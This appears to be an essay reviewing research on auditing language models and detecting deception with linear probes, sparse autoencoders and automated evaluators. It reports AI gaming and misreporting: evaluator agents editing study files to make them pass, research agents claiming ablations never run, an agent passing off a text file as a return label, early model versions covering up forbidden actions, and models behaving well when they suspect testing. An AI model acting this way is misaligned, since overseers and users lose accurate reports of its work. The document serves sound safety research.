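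With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was correct 35.5% of the time. The best tool had the model continue many text fragments outside the usual chat format, which raised this to 58%. No tool that examined internal activations did as well. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though in one case they increased the number of runs in which the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 to 8 of 16.

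Some tools made the agent perform worse by giving it a misleading prior. In one condition, it received summaries of another automated auditor's conversations, which mostly tried scenarios about high-stakes sabotage. The agent then questioned the model about a third as often as it would have otherwise. In half of the runs where it read the summaries, it used its questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation. It found a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 without the summaries. Another model became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. The summaries described this behaviour directly, but the agent misread it as sycophancy.

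*AuditBench* measures how often an investigator finds a planted behaviour. It is a much weaker measure of false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and a successful run can include nine wrong guesses. A fairer test of an investigator's priors would include models with nothing planted and let the investigator answer "nothing found". Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training.

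### Checking automated researchers

The published literature also provides known answers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component did. Its explanations often matched those of the human researchers. But without running any experiments, the underlying model could list attention heads from one of the circuits by number, along with their published roles. It had evidently memorised them, which the agent never mentioned during its analysis.

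Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its experimental results at all by mixing them with shuffled copies. The agent's accuracy barely changed until the shuffled share exceeded about 70%, then dropped sharply. The agent therefore relied on the evidence to some extent, since memory alone would have produced the same answers at every noise level. Moderate noise may have had little effect because the agent partly relied on memory or because it could still detect the pattern. Human experts who know the literature could take the same test.

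The published answers can also be wrong. Researchers had described one head in a Pythia model as attending to the previous token. When the team checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that reported this accurately would score lower than one that repeated the experts' label.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an agent that compares a study's plan with its code, reruns the experiments and tests whether the findings carry over to new models or data. Human reviewers found 87 failures in 30 studies, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 others. When it had no access to the code or could not run it, its agreement with the reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%.

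Several of the failures look like confirmation bias. One AI-written report said its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the original performance, meaning that it slightly reversed the preference it was supposed to reproduce. Another called a circuit important although ablating random components did more damage. Bai and colleagues suspect that research agents sometimes repeat conclusions memorized from the literature. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the project, Tan described agents that claimed to have run ablations that did not appear in their code. A preregistered plan would not have prevented this unless someone had compared the plan with what the code did.

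The 51 extra failures are less certain than the 67 that people also found. MechEvalAgent ran three times on each study, and an item failed if any run failed it. If each run had a 5% chance of failing a sound item, three runs would have a 14% chance of failing it. The human reviewers, who also co-wrote the paper, rated the agent's judgements highly, but only one reviewer examined each study.

MechEvalAgent also made errors in the other direction. Early versions sometimes edited a study's files so that the study would pass, or played down negative evidence, and the team had to restrict its access. Tan says nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an evaluator. One way to start would be to plant mistakes in sound studies, with half of the mistakes strengthening the expected conclusion and half weakening it. If the evaluator caught nine out of ten mistakes that weakened the conclusion but only four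 out of ten that strengthened it, its users would know it was biased toward the expected conclusion.

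## When the prior is a suspicion of deception

A researcher's prior belief matters most when she is investigating whether a model deceives people. Some researchers expect capable models to hide their aims, while others think this fear comes more from fiction than from evidence. Both groups have to interpret the results of deception probes, which researchers train on the activations behind honest and deceptive responses. Such a probe might detect a lie that leaves no trace in the transcript, but without that trace it is hard to check whether the probe is right.

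### How many lies the probes catch

Much of the later work builds on a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues described in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They paired statements of scientific fact with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the model's activations under the two instructions. They scored each new response by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless ones.

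Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a response by its average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe detected 73.2% of deceptive responses. The probe had not changed, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of harmless responses.

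Cooney and his co-authors then tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models that they had prompted to lie about trivia. All four did better on more capable models. The team also trained 13 models to hide something. One kind of model acts on the belief that the user is female, for example by choosing feminine forms in a French translation, but denies knowing the user's gender. Across the 13 models, the Goldowsky-Dill probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and of honest answers it classifies correctly) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the tested model's written reasoning scored 0.82, but partly because the team had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning.

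The failing probe still scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time. Ranking lies above honest answers is much easier than catching them at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect false claims in agents' reports to users. It ranked false reports above honest ones 97.9% of the time, but it caught only 56.8% of false reports at a threshold that flagged 2% of honest ones, and 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) compared six detectors on four models, with thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. No detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

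Superficial changes in style can also make a probe fail. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, a 2026 study of Gemma models, probes that were near perfect on ordinary text failed when the responses imitated pirates or Shakespeare. Training the probes on some of these styles restored their performance on others.

### What an active deception signal might mean

When a deception probe or a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "deception" activates, the model may be deceiving someone, processing text about deception, or playing a role.

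*AgentDecept* shows how well the second explanation can account for a high score. Zhang and colleagues replayed the agents' transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, a model that had written none of them, and trained the probe on that model's activations rather than on those of the agents that wrote the misleading reports. Such a monitor can be useful, but it detects deception in what a model reads. A similar score from a suspect model would therefore not show that it was representing its own intention to deceive.

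Role-play accounts for other high scores. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs. They compared these answers with true ones from the ordinary assistant, and the Goldowsky-Dill probe ranked the pairs correctly 86% of the time on a Llama model. But the true and false answers also followed different prompts. When both followed the same character's prompt, the figure fell to 44%, slightly worse than guessing.

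The probe seems to respond partly to disobedience. In another test, von Klinski and colleagues asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then gave the probe the model's activations for "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. The probe usually scored the true answer in such pairs as more deceptive. This may be because it was trained on true statements paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest, with those under the dishonest instruction labelled deceptive. Those statements disobeyed their instruction, so a probe that had learned to recognise disobedience would have separated the two groups just as well. This makes it hard to accept the claim in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that probes trained on pairs of instructions detect deceptive intent.

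Von Klinski's team trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer falsely, and the probe passed every test. But they had designed the training data with the tested confounders in mind, and they expect others to exist. An earlier probe did almost perfectly on all three of their confounder tests on one Gemma model, but still failed when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt.

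Even the wording of a reply can produce the signal. In one dataset that Al Zami and colleagues used, models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge ranks lies above honest answers 92% of the time, without using the model's activations. When the team compared only replies consisting of the sentence "I do not know the answer," directions derived from deceptive and honest characters did no better on Llama and Qwen models than random directions might. A direction derived from questions the model could or couldn't answer separated lies from honest replies on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third.

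These results suggest some tests for an active signal:

| Reading | The model honestly describes someone else's lie | The listener already knows the truth | Someone tells the model to stop role-playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is deceiving someone | Signal is weak | Model has less reason to lie, so the signal weakens | Model may go on lying, with the signal still strong |
| It is processing text about deception | Signal is strong | Signal stays strong | Signal stays strong |
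| It is playing a role | Signal is weak | Depends on the character | Model answers truthfully and the signal weakens |

A real signal may mix all three, and a strategic liar could confess when invited to stop role-playing. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of deception benchmarks, also recommends varying the incentive to deceive, because a false statement alone doesn't show that a model was pursuing a goal.

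Developers face the same choice of interpretations when they report internal evidence in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active when early versions of the model covered up forbidden actions. It took this as a sign that the model was aware of the deception, but the cover-up itself was probably stronger evidence. A model that writes code to hide a change has to process the idea of hiding, whatever else it represents. If such features have a 0.9 probability of being active when the model is aware that it is misleading someone and 0.7 when it isn't, finding them active raises a 60% belief in awareness only to 66%.

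Test awareness raises a similar problem. In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model misbehave more often in some tests. The model may have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, or the suppression may have made it worse at noticing that something in the scenario was wrong. Repeating the suppression in scenarios that the model treats as real would help distinguish these explanations.

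### Why the labels are uncertain

To measure how well a deception detector works, researchers need responses they can confidently label honest or deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody has such examples of strategic deception, in which a system tries to achieve something by creating a false belief.

A false statement may be a reflex rather than a strategy. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play misleads its owner, but it may just have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it probably isn't reasoning about what the owner thinks. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may not be trying to influence what Alice believes. To tell reflex from strategy, researchers have to change the situation, especially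 what the listener believes, and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

Role-play also makes the labels unreliable. In a popular benchmark, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must answer the President's question about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but it also described its posture and expression, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may therefore have been writing lines for a character who lies, rather than trying to deceive the user.

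A prompt can change what the model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen would count as a lie in many datasets because it contradicts what the model says elsewhere, but it may be closer to an honest mistake.

Researchers can't fully avoid these problems by training a model to lie. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. When a probe fails on one of these models, the probe may be bad or the model may not have been lying. Suppose a researcher is 70% confident that a probe detects lies. A working probe fails on a real lie with probability 0.1. If the probe doesn't work or the model isn't lying, it fails with probability 0.95. A failure then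 lowers her confidence to 56% if there was an even chance that the trained model was lying, and to 31% if that chance was 90%.

Cooney and colleagues got better evidence by checking the models' written reasoning for the hidden belief and testing whether the belief affected unrelated tasks. In one of their two base models, the belief about the user's gender showed up in 78% of new situations where it was relevant. But as they and Smith's team note, anyone who demonstrates the hidden belief has already detected the lie by some method. The test set contains only lies that somebody can detect, so a detector's score on it may overstate how well the detector catches other lies.

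### What a flag is worth

Suppose these problems were solved, and a probe caught 95% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of 95. If 1 in 1,000 responses were deceptive, then among 100,000 responses the probe would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 9% of flagged responses would be deceptive. If 20% of responses were deceptive, about 96% of flagged responses would be deceptive.

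The same calculation for the detection rates that researchers have measured gives:

| Deceptive responses flagged | Honest responses flagged | Probability of deception after a flag, prior 0.1% | After a flag, prior 20% | After no flag, prior 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (hypothetical) | 1% | 9% | 96% | 1% |
| 73.2% (corrected Goldowsky-Dill probe) | 1% | 7% | 95% | 6% |
| 56.8% (*AgentDecept*) | 2% | 3% | 88% | 10% |
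| 18.9% (*AgentDecept*) | 1% | 2% | 83% | 17% |

With a 20% prior on deception, a flag from the weakest of these detectors raises the probability substantially, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to 17%. Someone who concludes from the absence of a flag that the model is not deceptive ignores that remaining chance.

The figures also depend on which honest responses were used to measure the 1%. Developers usually set the threshold on ordinary requests. If the probe flags 20% of honest responses in the kind of role-play under investigation, its likelihood ratio drops from 95 to 4.75, and a flag raises a 20% prior probability of deception to only 54%.

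A researcher can easily confuse the probability that a model is a deceiver with the probability that a particular response is deceptive. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is a deceiver, and that a deceiver would lie in 1 of every 200 responses. Her prior for any one response is then 0.2 × 1/200, or 0.1%, so a flagged response has a 9% probability of being deceptive. If she uses 20% as the prior for the response, she will report 96%. A flag on one randomly chosen response should raise her suspicion of the model only from 20% to 27%, because most flags would be false alarms even if the model were a deceiver. Further flags would raise it more, but not by much if the same misleading phrase keeps setting off the probe.

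### Acting on a small probability

People who worry about deception may feel that 9% sounds too reassuring. But they can act on 9% without pretending that it is higher. Suppose that missing a deceptive response costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, and that acting on the flag prevents the damage. If p is the probability of deception, ignoring the flag has an expected cost of 20 × p, and acting has an expected cost of 1 − p. Acting is cheaper when

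20 × p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21

which is about 5%. At 9%, she should act.

How probable deception must be to justify acting depends on the action. Asking a person to read one transcript takes little effort, so it may be justified at 5% or less. Withdrawing a model from use does far more harm if the alarm is false. If missing a deceptive model were only twice as bad as withdrawing an honest one, the threshold for withdrawal would be one in three, and a 9% probability after a single flag wouldn't justify it.

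At a prior of 20%, she is above the 5% threshold for acting before she runs any probe. If the hypothetical detector doesn't flag a response, her probability of deception falls to 1%, and she can stop worrying about that response. If the weaker *AgentDecept* probe doesn't flag it at its strict setting, the probability falls only to 17%, so she should act whether or not that probe flags anything.

If a researcher exaggerates the probability of deception to make sure that others take it seriously, the harm of missing it may count twice. Suppose she multiplies the odds by 20 because a miss would be so harmful, and a manager who trusts her figure then applies a 5% threshold for acting for the same reason. They will act whenever her original estimate is above about 0.26%.

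### Values in scientific judgement

Some philosophers deny that researchers can leave values to the people who act. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953):

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never establishes a hypothesis with certainty.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
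4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Nobody would demand the same evidence for both, so scientists make value judgements in their work.

Richard Jeffrey, who devised the updating rule for uncertain evidence, rejected the first premise in 1956. He held that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses. The same hypothesis may bear on many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard for accepting it could suit them all. A scientist assessing a flagged response would report a probability of 9% and let the reviewer and the manager each apply their own threshold. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who states a probability accepts the hypothesis that this probability is correct.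 Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in a hypothesis isn't the same as accepting a claim about that degree.

Heather Douglas revived Rudner's position in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by pointing to choices scientists make before they have any probability to report. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Someone who classifies a borderline slide has to choose which kind of error to risk, and that choice affects every later calculation.

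Labelling transcripts involves the same kind of choice. Suppose a probe flags 90 of 100 clear lies and 10 of 50 role-played ones. A team that counts the role-played lies as deceptive will report that the probe catches 67% of deceptive responses, whereas a team that excludes them will report 90%. A reader who has only one of these figures can't calculate the other. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore works for a flag only if the researchers publish the borderline cases separately or show how the result changes when those cases are labelled differently.

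Douglas doesn't think values should take the place of evidence. In later work, she distinguishes between using values to decide how much evidence is enough and using them as reasons to believe something. The serious harm a missed deception could do is a good reason to investigate a flag, but it doesn't make the flag more likely to be right.

### Suspicion and innocence as starting points

A prior of 20% also needs a defence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming, the covert pursuit of unwanted goals by AI systems, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers, who were raising her like a child, treated such moments as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped for the same from his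 own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange. When Terrace reviewed the video recordings systematically, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they expected.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. Many of these studies rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions or a clear theory, and describe models as if they had human intentions. In one study, models told to give wrong answers to dangerous questions did so. This result fits the worrying explanation that models will hide their abilities, but also the mundane one that they follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether models waver as much between conflicting instructions about desserts as between conflicting instructions about shutting down. They also point out that most authors in this field come from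 a small community that already worries about powerful AI, and so may read too much into their findings.

They apply the same caution to claims about test awareness. A model that can tell whether a transcript comes from an evaluation doesn't necessarily know that it is being evaluated. An image classifier can distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes without knowing where its own computer is.

These criticisms lower the likelihood ratio of many published results, but they don't show that models are honest. Summerfield and colleagues say that the evidence supports no strong claim either way. They also say that scheming could arise because training can reward unintended behaviour and because models learn from text that is full of human schemes.

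A prior belief that a model is honest needs evidence too, and good behaviour in tests may provide very little. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour aren't robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Suppose an honest model always passes a test, and a deceptive one passes with probability 0.95 because it behaves well when it suspects it is being tested. A pass then lowers a 20% probability of deception only to 19%. Further passes may add little, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it.

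Appealing to simplicity doesn't help either. Summerfield's team cites the old principle that one shouldn't attribute an animal's behaviour to complex thought when a simpler explanation will do. That is a reason to test the simple explanation first, and perhaps to give it a higher prior, but it's no guide to how much higher. And if a model misled someone, finding a simple explanation doesn't change that fact.

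Measured rates of deception are a better starting point than either attitude. *AgentDecept* pairs each of 477 tasks that put an agent under pressure with a version without the pressure, the kind of control condition that Summerfield and colleagues found missing. In one task, an agent couldn't open a return label that it had to forward. It wrote a text file, sent it under the label's filename and told the user that it had sent the label. Rates varied widely between the nine models tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro misled users most often, and Claude Opus 5 had no confirmed cases.

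The evaluator was a language model, and it judged whether a report misled the user, not whether the agent meant it to. A researcher could therefore use these rates as a prior for whether a similar agent's report is false, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the agent has hidden aims.
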